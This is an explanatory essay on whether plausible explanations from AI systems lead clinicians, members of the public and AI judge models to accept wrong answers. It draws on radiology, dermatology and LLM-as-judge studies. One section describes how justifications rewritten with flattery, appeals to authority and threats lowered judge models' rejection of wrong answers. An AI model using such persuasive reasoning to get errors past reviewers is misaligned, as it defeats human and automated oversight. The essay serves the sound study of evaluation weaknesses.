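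Wrong advice can mislead professionals even without an explanation. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 experiment by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians interpreted electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Correct advice from a computer made the physicians more accurate, but incorrect advice made them far less accurate than they were with no advice. An experiment that gave professionals wrong advice with an explanation, and compared them only with unaided colleagues, therefore couldn't show whether the explanation added to the harm.

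How much an explanation should help can partly be calculated. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (online 2013), Lehner, Mullin and Cohen analyse what happens when a fallible system advises a fallible person. The advice is useful mainly if the person can recognise when the system or their own judgement is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, considering the advice and sometimes rejecting it is counterproductive.

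Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a system is right in 80% of cases and a user in 70%. A user who always accepts the system's answer will be right 80% of the time. One who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements will be right 75% of the time. To beat 80%, the user has to overrule more wrong answers than right ones. An explanation is useful if it helps the user choose which answers to overrule. An explanation that only makes the user agree more often, whether the system is right or wrong, would raise the accuracy of the user who overrules at random from 75% towards 80% without helping them recognise errors.

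That might be acceptable to someone who just wants good decisions, but it is useless to an evaluator, who asked the reviewer to find out whether the system was right in 80% of cases. A useful experiment for evaluators would have combined Nah's design with Dijkstra's material by giving professionals advice known to be wrong and showing explanations to only some of them.

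## Do reviewers of today's AI systems show the same bias?

Medical researchers have since knowingly given professionals wrong advice and shown explanations to only some of them. The wrong advice itself did considerable harm in these trials. The evidence that explanations added to the harm is weaker for specialists than for the public or for AI models used to judge other models' answers.

### Heatmaps that failed to warn clinicians

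Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They judged two cases without help, then six more with an AI model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

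A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Adding the reported changes to the clinicians' unaided accuracy gives:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Accurate model, no explanation | 75.9% |
| Accurate model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

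The biased advice alone lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations did not measurably change this loss. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations than without them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so any extra harm from them was probably less than three points.

But these heatmaps gave implausible reasons for the wrong diagnoses. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the explanations obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice. The heatmaps showed the model focusing on areas unrelated to the illness, such as low bone density in a patient over 80. The trial therefore tested whether bad explanations make clinicians more cautious, and it leaves open whether plausible ones make them less careful. The clinicians lost accuracy mostly by accepting diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have.

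Other experiments found that wrong advice reduced accuracy more, but they did not test whether explanations contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

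In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did so, and those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free ones.

When a system is reasonably accurate, explanations tend to improve specialists' accuracy only slightly or not at all. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence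 in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI advice raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations added no significant gain. In a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 of the dermatologists did worse with them and 34 did better. These averages don't measure how many wrong predictions people accepted because of the explanations.

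### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A heatmap makes no argument, so it is a poor stand-in for the fluent reasons that language models write. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written ones. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and gave each of them 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4:

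- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, with a short justification for each;
- step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes. The table shows how radiologists' accuracy changed compared with working alone, and how often they gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, only the first diagnosis counts as GPT-4's. Some values in the table are ranges because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

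| Format | Change in accuracy (points) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Agreed with right diagnoses | Agreed with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the radiologists working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's mistakes. The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion when the reasoning is compared with a single diagnosis. The group sizes imply that radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses in 28 of 92 instances (30%) when they saw the reasoning and in 34 of 120 (28%) when they saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning didn't make them noticeably more likely to accept a mistake, but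 it didn't help them catch more mistakes either. They did catch more mistakes with the reasoning than with the list.

GPT-4's answers also differed between formats. It was right about one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. One case can account for up to five points of accuracy, so better answers could explain much of the 7.2-point gap between those two groups. The reasoning still had a significant advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right (p = 0.016). But when the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in every format or incorrect in every format, accuracy was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

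The result for lists is surprising, since doctors routinely list possible diagnoses, partly to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking about what might be missing. Alternatively, the wrong first entries in the lists may have been more convincing than the mistakes in the other formats. GPT-4 made only seven such mistakes in the list format and four or five in the others, so one or two convincing ones could have made a large difference.

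The step-by-step result is still the best evidence here against a strong version of the bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to defer to a system because it resembles human deliberation, and that asking models to give users reasons should be discouraged altogether. The paper offers no new data, and Spitzer's radiologists deferred to wrong reasoning no more than to a bare answer. However, the radiologists could check only whether the steps made medical sense, not whether GPT-4 had used them, and *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that clinical models' correct answers often have less faithful explanations than their incorrect ones.

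Other clinical evidence is mixed. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians saw both correct and incorrect recommendations. They did better overall at agreeing with the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones when they had explanations.

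### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

Many medical AI systems now support their answers with references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built one called CORA for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to the sources it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without CORA. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

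Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Whether they switched depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

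The second row looks like the most worrying form of the bias. In 15 of 23 cases, physicians who had already answered correctly switched to a wrong answer that seemed to be backed by a source.

Something other than the citations may explain part of the difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not choose at random which wrong answers would have convincing ones. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations were convincing, after seeing CORA's answer. They were told to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct, but someone who was already wavering might have read the sources more generously. Wrong answers with relevant-looking sources may also be closer to the truth, and so more tempting even without a citation. To measure the effect of the citations, researchers would have to remove them from some of the wrong answers at random.

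The physicians were relying on supporting sources, a cue that usually works. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. It would therefore be unreasonable to tell physicians to ignore citations.

### Reasons and members of the public

Two studies of people who were not specialists come closer to isolating what a reason does to the acceptance of a wrong answer.

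*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), a study from Saarland University, had 218 online participants rate the suitability of six job applicants. The researchers invited people interested in personnel selection but did not require them to be recruiters. Everyone saw the applicants' CVs and an AI system's evaluations, which were accurate for three applicants and 40% lower than deserved for the other three. Half the participants also received explanations of the evaluations.

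The researchers expected explanations to expose mistakes by drawing attention to places where the evaluation did not fit the CV, but the explanations had the opposite effect. They made little difference when the evaluations were accurate, but when the evaluations were wrong, participants who had explanations stayed closer to the given scores. People adjusted the inaccurate scores more than the accurate ones, so they noticed that something was wrong, but explanations made them correct the scores less. A rating can reveal this kind of partial acceptance, unlike a verdict of acceptable or not acceptable.

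Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked whether reasons can change people's minds even about common sense. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and picked the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote a reason for and a reason against every answer. Participants recruited online, again not specialists, gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Averaging the two sets of questions gives:

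| What participants saw | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Reason for the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Reason against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both reasons | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Reasons in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers seem less so. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall average barely changed. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for the obvious, readers suspect there must be some doubt about it. For example, giving a reason to think that a dropped glass will break might make readers wonder whether it will.

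The ratings of answers shown without reasons came from an earlier study, so some of the change may be due to different raters. A difference in raters can't explain why wrong answers scored 2.84 with a reason in their favour and 1.91 with a reason against, since the same study collected both sets of ratings.

Seeing reasons both for and against an answer did not help participants in Palta's experiment either. They rated right and wrong answers more alike when they saw both reasons than when they saw none, whereas participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues judged answers better when they saw both sides. This is probably because Palod's participants were close to guessing at the start, while Palta's could already tell sensible answers from silly ones, so the arguments mostly gave them grounds to doubt what they knew. A specialist reviewing answers in a familiar field may be in the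 same position as Palta's participants, although people rate the plausibility of everyday events more loosely than specialists assess a prescription.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations can improve people's decisions without making the AI's mistakes easier to spot. The 240 online participants, who were not car dealers or valuers, judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations made participants more accurate by making them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

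This is possible because the advice was right 75% of the time. Suppose explanations make people follow an extra 10% of the right advice and an extra 10% of the wrong advice. In every 100 decisions, they gain 7.5 correct ones and lose 2.5, so their accuracy rises by five percentage points even though they accept more mistakes.

Explanations can also help with both kinds of advice, as they did with law-school admission questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026).

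### The average effect of explanations

Studies have found conflicting results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between set options. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) On average, across 7,706 participants, people who had AI advice with explanations performed slightly better than people who had the advice alone. In a separate comparison with 4,589 participants, people who had advice with explanations also did better than people with no help.

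Studies with a higher risk of bias from weak design or reporting tended to show larger gains, so the true benefit of explanations may be even smaller than the average suggests. The meta-analysis covered explanations that show which features of a case influenced the prediction, explanations that show what would have changed it, and explanations that give similar examples. Haag found no significant difference between these three types, but none of them is much like a paragraph of argument from a language model.

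A meta-analysis of accuracy would also count a result like Mishra's, in which people accepted more wrong advice, as a success for explanations.

### AI models as judges

AI developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to grade other models' answers. Researchers can test these judges far more thoroughly than they can test physicians, because they can show the same model the same answer with many different reasons without earlier trials affecting later grades.

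Cai and colleagues found in October 2026 that the 14 models described earlier accepted both right and wrong answers more readily when shown a justification. A typical justification described what the image supposedly showed. For a question about which country had the second-lowest income per person, the justification gave readings from the ends of the lines on a chart, named Pakistan as the lowest, and concluded that the answer was Ethiopia.

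One control was a generic reason that began "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" and never mentioned anything specific in the image. The other was a reason taken from a different question in the same field. For the question about incomes, for example, the model might be given a reason about Tajikistan's share of the burden of disease. Human raters scored real reasons at about 4.5 out of 5 for coherence as arguments for the answer, and both controls at about 1.9.

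The empty reason raised the criterion, c, by only 0.08, while the mismatched one raised it by 0.95 and increased the models' rejection rate for right answers by 30.7 percentage points. The empty reason is the better control, because a judge might sensibly treat a mismatched reason as a sign that the answer is wrong. People may pay less attention than the models to what a reason contains, since Lack and colleagues cite evidence that even random explanations can make people trust a system.

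Plausible reasons also reversed confident judgments. When given no reason, a model rated some wrong answers "definitely incorrect". It accepted 36–39% of those same answers when they came with a plausible reason, and rated 23% of them "definitely correct". It accepted only 10% when they came with the empty reason.

Cai and colleagues then had a model rewrite the reasons to be more persuasive, using 41 techniques that included flattery, appeals to authority and threats. On average, the rewritten reasons misled the judges no more than plain justifications did. The share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.5 points with the persuasive versions, 12.7 with plain justifications and 13.8 with chains of thought.

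The difficulty of the questions could have caused the effect, since the models could answer only about half of them correctly. The researchers therefore added 70 easy questions, which the models answered correctly 93.2% of the time on average, and paired them with wrong answers. The models rejected 84% of these answers when no reasons were given and 77% when persuasive reasons were added, with 11 of the 14 models doing worse. The effect was smaller when the models could answer the questions, but it remained. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, answered all 70 questions correctly when asked directly, but persuasive reasons still lowered its rejection rate by 6.2 points.

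On the main set, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when the answers came with reasons. But Luna accepted more wrong answers with reasons on a separate set of questions about finding objects in pictures. On that set, plain reasons lowered the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. The rate fell further, to 50.3%, when the researchers drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The box showed only where that object was, and a wrong answer could name an object that was in the picture.

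Reasons normally raised the models' average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase was larger, 0.20 to 0.23, when the answer and the reason were merged into a single response, as they are in most chatbots' replies.

Cai and colleagues tested five remedies on ten of the models, each a single sentence added to the judge's instructions:

- be conservative about accepting the answer;
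- work out your own answer before checking this one;
- the explanation may bias you;
- the explanation may be persuasive;
- summarise the explanation before judging.

The first two worked best, increasing the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13% respectively compared with explanations alone. The models still accepted more right answers than they had without explanations. These increases are relative. With persuasive explanations, the 14 models rejected 30% of wrong answers on average, so a 25% increase would bring that to about 37%, still below the 42% they rejected without explanations. The results also varied between models. Telling the models to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

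Asking the models to be cautious probably helped more than warning them about explanations because the explanations had mainly lowered their threshold for accepting an answer. An instruction to be cautious directly raises that threshold, whereas a warning that an explanation may be biased doesn't indicate which answers to reject.

### Using advice and grading answers

Most of the evidence from people concerns those who use a system's advice, rather than reviewers who must decide whether the system is good enough. In the trials by Jabbour, Spitzer and Chanda, clinicians gave their own diagnoses or answers, which the researchers scored. Hunsicker's participants rated applicants, Mishra's judged prices, and Haag's meta-analysis measures how well people performed a task.

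The findings about grading come mainly from Cai's AI models and from people who were not specialists. Palta's participants rated answers that someone else had supplied, and Palod's judged whether a model's answers were correct. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), members of the public judged whether AI output was true, with various kinds of supporting information. The closest study to specialists grading a system is by Umerenkov and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). Explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a significant number of errors. The summary doesn't report agreement with right and wrong diagnoses separately.

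A physician who uses advice has to settle on one diagnosis, so a wrong suggestion misleads her only if it replaces the one she would have given. A grader can approve an answer she would never have given, as MYCIN's reviewers did whenever they marked a treatment as an acceptable alternative, so a plausible reason can sway her more easily. But a grader also knows her job is to find mistakes, which may make her more sceptical than a busy physician who wants help. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to ask specialists to grade the same right and wrong answers with and without written reasons, and none of these trials did.

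## Why does subject knowledge not always protect a reviewer?

A specialist can know everything needed to reject an answer and still accept it. Any infectious-disease physician would know that ceftriaxone does not work against Listeria. In the hypothetical meningitis case, the reviewer approved the prescription because he never connected that knowledge with the rods in the laboratory report.

### Do experts resist wrong advice better than novices?

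Researchers often describe experts and novices as making opposite mistakes. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to discount even good advice from AI, while novices tend to follow even bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to over-rely on AI, because they are less able to judge whether it is right.

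People who discount all advice will reject wrong answers without being any better at recognising them. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners made decisions about Barrett's oesophagus, an abnormal change in the lining of the gullet, before and after seeing an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a correct decision to a wrong one, while non-experts were significantly more likely to use the suggestion to correct a mistake.

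*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays, handled wrong advice. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with the help of advice, which was wrong in two. The radiologists were better at grading the advice, rating wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than right advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians.

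Yet the quality of the advice affected radiologists' and other physicians' diagnoses about equally. Radiologists did 40.1% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 37.5% better. When the advice was wrong, 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases. Some of these mistakes would probably have happened anyway, but nobody worked without advice, so it is unclear how many. Experience protected reviewers more in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but still far from completely.

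Neither experiment tested whether explanations affect experts less than novices. Two years later, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) did vary the explanations in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They showed 222 physicians advice with or without marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.7% among physicians who were not radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4% among radiologists (p = 0.12). These results don't establish that radiologists are less easily swayed, because the two gains are similar and the researchers' model did not test the difference between them. All the advice was also correct, so the experiment can't show whether a plausible reason for a wrong answer sways experts less.

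Experience with AI, which is different from subject knowledge, seems to give some protection against its wrong answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before switched to its wrong answers 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people who had not. They also switched to its right answers slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%), so part of the protection came from a general reluctance to switch.

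### Explaining an answer makes it seem likelier

A natural way to check an answer is to ask how it could be right. Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argued that they temporarily assume it is true to see how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they interpret the evidence in its favour, look for different information, and neglect alternatives.

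*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) shows how strong this effect can be. In the study, 307 psychology students received information about two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the information showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students then explained in writing why such a link might exist. Afterwards, all the students estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success on a scale from −1 to 1.

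| What students explained | Average estimate of the correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers might be better firefighters | 0.65 |
| Why there might be no link | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers might be worse firefighters | −0.17 |

All the students had seen the same evidence, and they were about equally confident in their estimates. When students explained two of the three possibilities, the effect disappeared, and their average estimates were between 0.26 and 0.33 whichever two they explained. Hirt and Markman think explaining a second possibility made students realise the matter was less predictable than they had thought.

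These students wrote their own explanations, whereas a reviewer reads the system's. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested the effect of reading an explanation by showing 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Half the participants also read an explanation of each claim. The explanation for the Black Death claim was that people avoided the infected, stayed at home and, if they could afford it, fled to the country. This describes how quarantines might have worked but gives no evidence that they ended the plague. Even so, average confidence in the five claims was 70.0% with explanations and 58.9% without.

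Explanations seemed to have less effect when people already knew the subject. Many participants said the claim about how vaccines work matched what they knew, and they were confident in it with or without an explanation. A specialist probably has similar protection on routine questions. But evaluators often choose difficult cases, as MYCIN's developers did for their last trial, and a specialist may have no firm opinion on those to rely on.

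### Seeing the answer first

An answer can influence how a reviewer looks at a case even when it comes without a reason. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of an initial suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that wrong advice anchored physicians, who then searched the X-ray for signs that fitted the suggested diagnosis. The researchers didn't test this, but it would explain why wrong advice did particular damage in two cases where the abnormality was in a place readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of a lung. Radiologists learn to check these places, but a ready-made diagnosis gives them less reason to do so.

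People also judge an answer differently if they didn't produce it. Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, asked people to identify 60 countries from their outlines and a few facts, such as population and literacy rate. Other people then judged those answers without seeing any reasons for them. Only 32% of the answers were right. The people who produced them were 38% confident on average. The people judging them were 50% confident, and their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. Koehler and Harvey's explanation is that people who produce an answer usually consider several others first, and so remember that other answers are possible.

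Asking the judges to write down one alternative did not help, and their average confidence was 52%. This differs from Hirt and Markman's result, perhaps because naming an alternative takes less thought than explaining how it could be true. But the tasks were very different, and Koehler and Harvey had only 14 people in each group.

Judging someone else's answer does not always make people too generous. Koehler and Harvey describe an earlier experiment in which participants playing nurses estimated a treatment's chances of success more realistically than those playing the psychiatrists who had chosen it. They think people's generosity depends partly on whether they have to come up with the alternatives themselves. Reviewers may therefore be fairly critical when a case has a few well-known treatments, but too generous when they would have to think of the right answer unprompted.

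### What it costs to check

Reading an explanation takes seconds, but checking an answer can mean working through the whole case. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

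In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer. The researchers attribute this to the fact that solving a large maze takes much more effort than following a line through it. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were harder to follow, and people who received them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who received no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall was in a different colour, none of 15 people accepted a wrong suggestion.

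People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. A specialist reviewer usually has little to gain from catching one more mistake, and may have many answers to review. In MYCIN's last trial, each reviewer graded 100 prescriptions.

Expertise makes checking easier because a specialist doesn't have to look up what each drug does. But it may also make checking seem unnecessary when every statement in an explanation is familiar.

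The mazes also had an advantage over many real reviews because their explanations always revealed the mistake, whereas the reason given for prescribing ceftriaxone did not reveal it.

### When several answers might be acceptable

Checking an answer is harder still when there is no agreed right one. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) borrow a distinction between intellective and judgemental tasks from research on group decisions. An intellective task, such as a mathematical puzzle, has an answer that one person can prove to another, while a judgemental task, such as deciding which of two paintings is better, does not.

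Prescribing antibiotics is partly a matter of judgement. A drug that can't kill the organism is plainly wrong, but MYCIN's reviewers often disagreed about which other treatments were acceptable. A reviewer who would have chosen a different treatment has to decide whether a competent colleague could defend the prescription, and a plausible explanation gives the reviewer that defence.

Suppose a system recommends one antibiotic where the reviewer would have given two. Without a reason, the prescription might look like an oversight. If the system adds that "a single drug carries less risk of side effects", the prescription looks like a considered choice, and the reviewer may mark it as an acceptable alternative. But that reason would fit almost any single-drug prescription, and it doesn't show that this patient can safely do without the second antibiotic.

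Knowledge could even make a reviewer more lenient here, since an expert can imagine more circumstances in which an unusual treatment would be sensible.

### How much should a plausible reason count?

It isn't irrational to become more confident in an answer after reading a good reason for it. The question is how much more confident. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right before the reviewer sees the reason. Let *a* be the share of right answers that come with plausible reasons, and *b* the share of wrong answers that do. Then

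P(right, given a plausible reason) = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and gives plausible reasons for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After reading a plausible reason, the reviewer's belief should rise from 0.70 to

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73.

The rise is small because plausible reasons are almost as common for wrong answers as for right ones. Its size depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which here is about 1.2. A reviewer who assumes a ratio of 5 will raise their belief to 0.92 and expect about 8% of the answers with plausible reasons to be wrong, when the true figure is about 27%.

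A ratio of 5 might be reasonable for a human colleague, since people who have guessed an answer often struggle to justify it. Language models don't have this difficulty, and GPT-4o wrote persuasive reasons for wrong answers in the experiment by Palta and colleagues. Experts may therefore misjudge a system's reasons by using a rule that has worked well with people.

Expertise should help by lowering *b*. If a specialist can spot the flaws in half of the plausible reasons given for wrong answers, *b* falls from 0.80 to 0.40. A reason that still seems plausible should then raise the specialist's belief to 0.85. But this works only if the reasons contain something a specialist can recognise as wrong. Everything in the reason given in the meningitis case was true, so knowing more about ceftriaxone would not have made it less plausible.

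In the same example, an implausible reason is much stronger evidence than a plausible one. Only 5% of right answers have implausible reasons, compared with 20% of wrong ones, so an implausible reason should lower the reviewer's belief from 0.70 to 0.37. People may not respond this strongly, since the implausible heatmaps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues did not measurably reduce the harm from wrong advice.

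### Reasons also make the source seem more reliable

An explanation can change what people think of the source as well as the answer. In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn presented the same claims as conversations between two people. Participants rated the speaker's reliability at 58.4% when the speaker explained the claim and 45.0% when the speaker only stated it. In a third experiment, each participant rated either the claim or the speaker, but not both, and explanations again raised both ratings.

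The largest experiment had 959 participants and presented the speaker as either an expert or a layperson.

| Speaker | Confidence in the claim without an explanation | Confidence with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% |

An explanation raised confidence in a layperson's claim about twice as much as in an expert's, bringing it close to the level of an expert's unexplained claim. Tešić and Hahn suggest that something similar may account for an earlier finding that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts. The technical details may have led readers to think an expert had written the explanations.

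This is a particular problem in an evaluation, where reviewers are supposed to find out how reliable the system is. If good reasons on the first few cases convince a reviewer that the system is competent, they may give it the benefit of the doubt on later ones. They would then be judging the answers by their opinion of the system, when the answers were meant to test it. Tešić and Hahn did not study this, and their participants were members of the public who read only explanations that earlier raters had considered good.

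### Reasons that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. They illustrate this with mazes. If an AI system answers that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can confirm the answer by following the route. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit shows that someone can reach it, not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help much, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would.

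The reviewer can confirm the reason given for ceftriaxone, that it works against the two most common bacteria, without learning whether it works against the one in the patient's spinal fluid. A more useful reason would include what the laboratory found and which drugs are active against it. He could check the finding against the laboratory report in a few seconds, and a specialist would know at once whether those drugs were active against it.

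An explanation that people can verify is valuable even when the system is poor. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI system that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell from the system's explanations whether its answer is right, they can accept the right answers and work out the rest alone. Their accuracy will be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

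To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed people to verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the results were already known, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

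Fok and Weld's argument also implies that a reason doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. If a system reached the right prescription through a strange process but cites a laboratory result that supports it, the reviewer can still check that result. They limit this claim to individual decisions. Someone who wants to predict how the system will handle other cases still needs to know what actually produced its answers.

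Some answers are hard to verify even with an explanation. An explanation can make a used car's price seem reasonable without proving that the car is worth it. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed right advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

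### Logic questions and picture puzzles

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an April 2026 study of 80 science and engineering students. The students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They all saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. Three of the four groups of 20 also saw reasons or probabilities.

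| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with the model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with the model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

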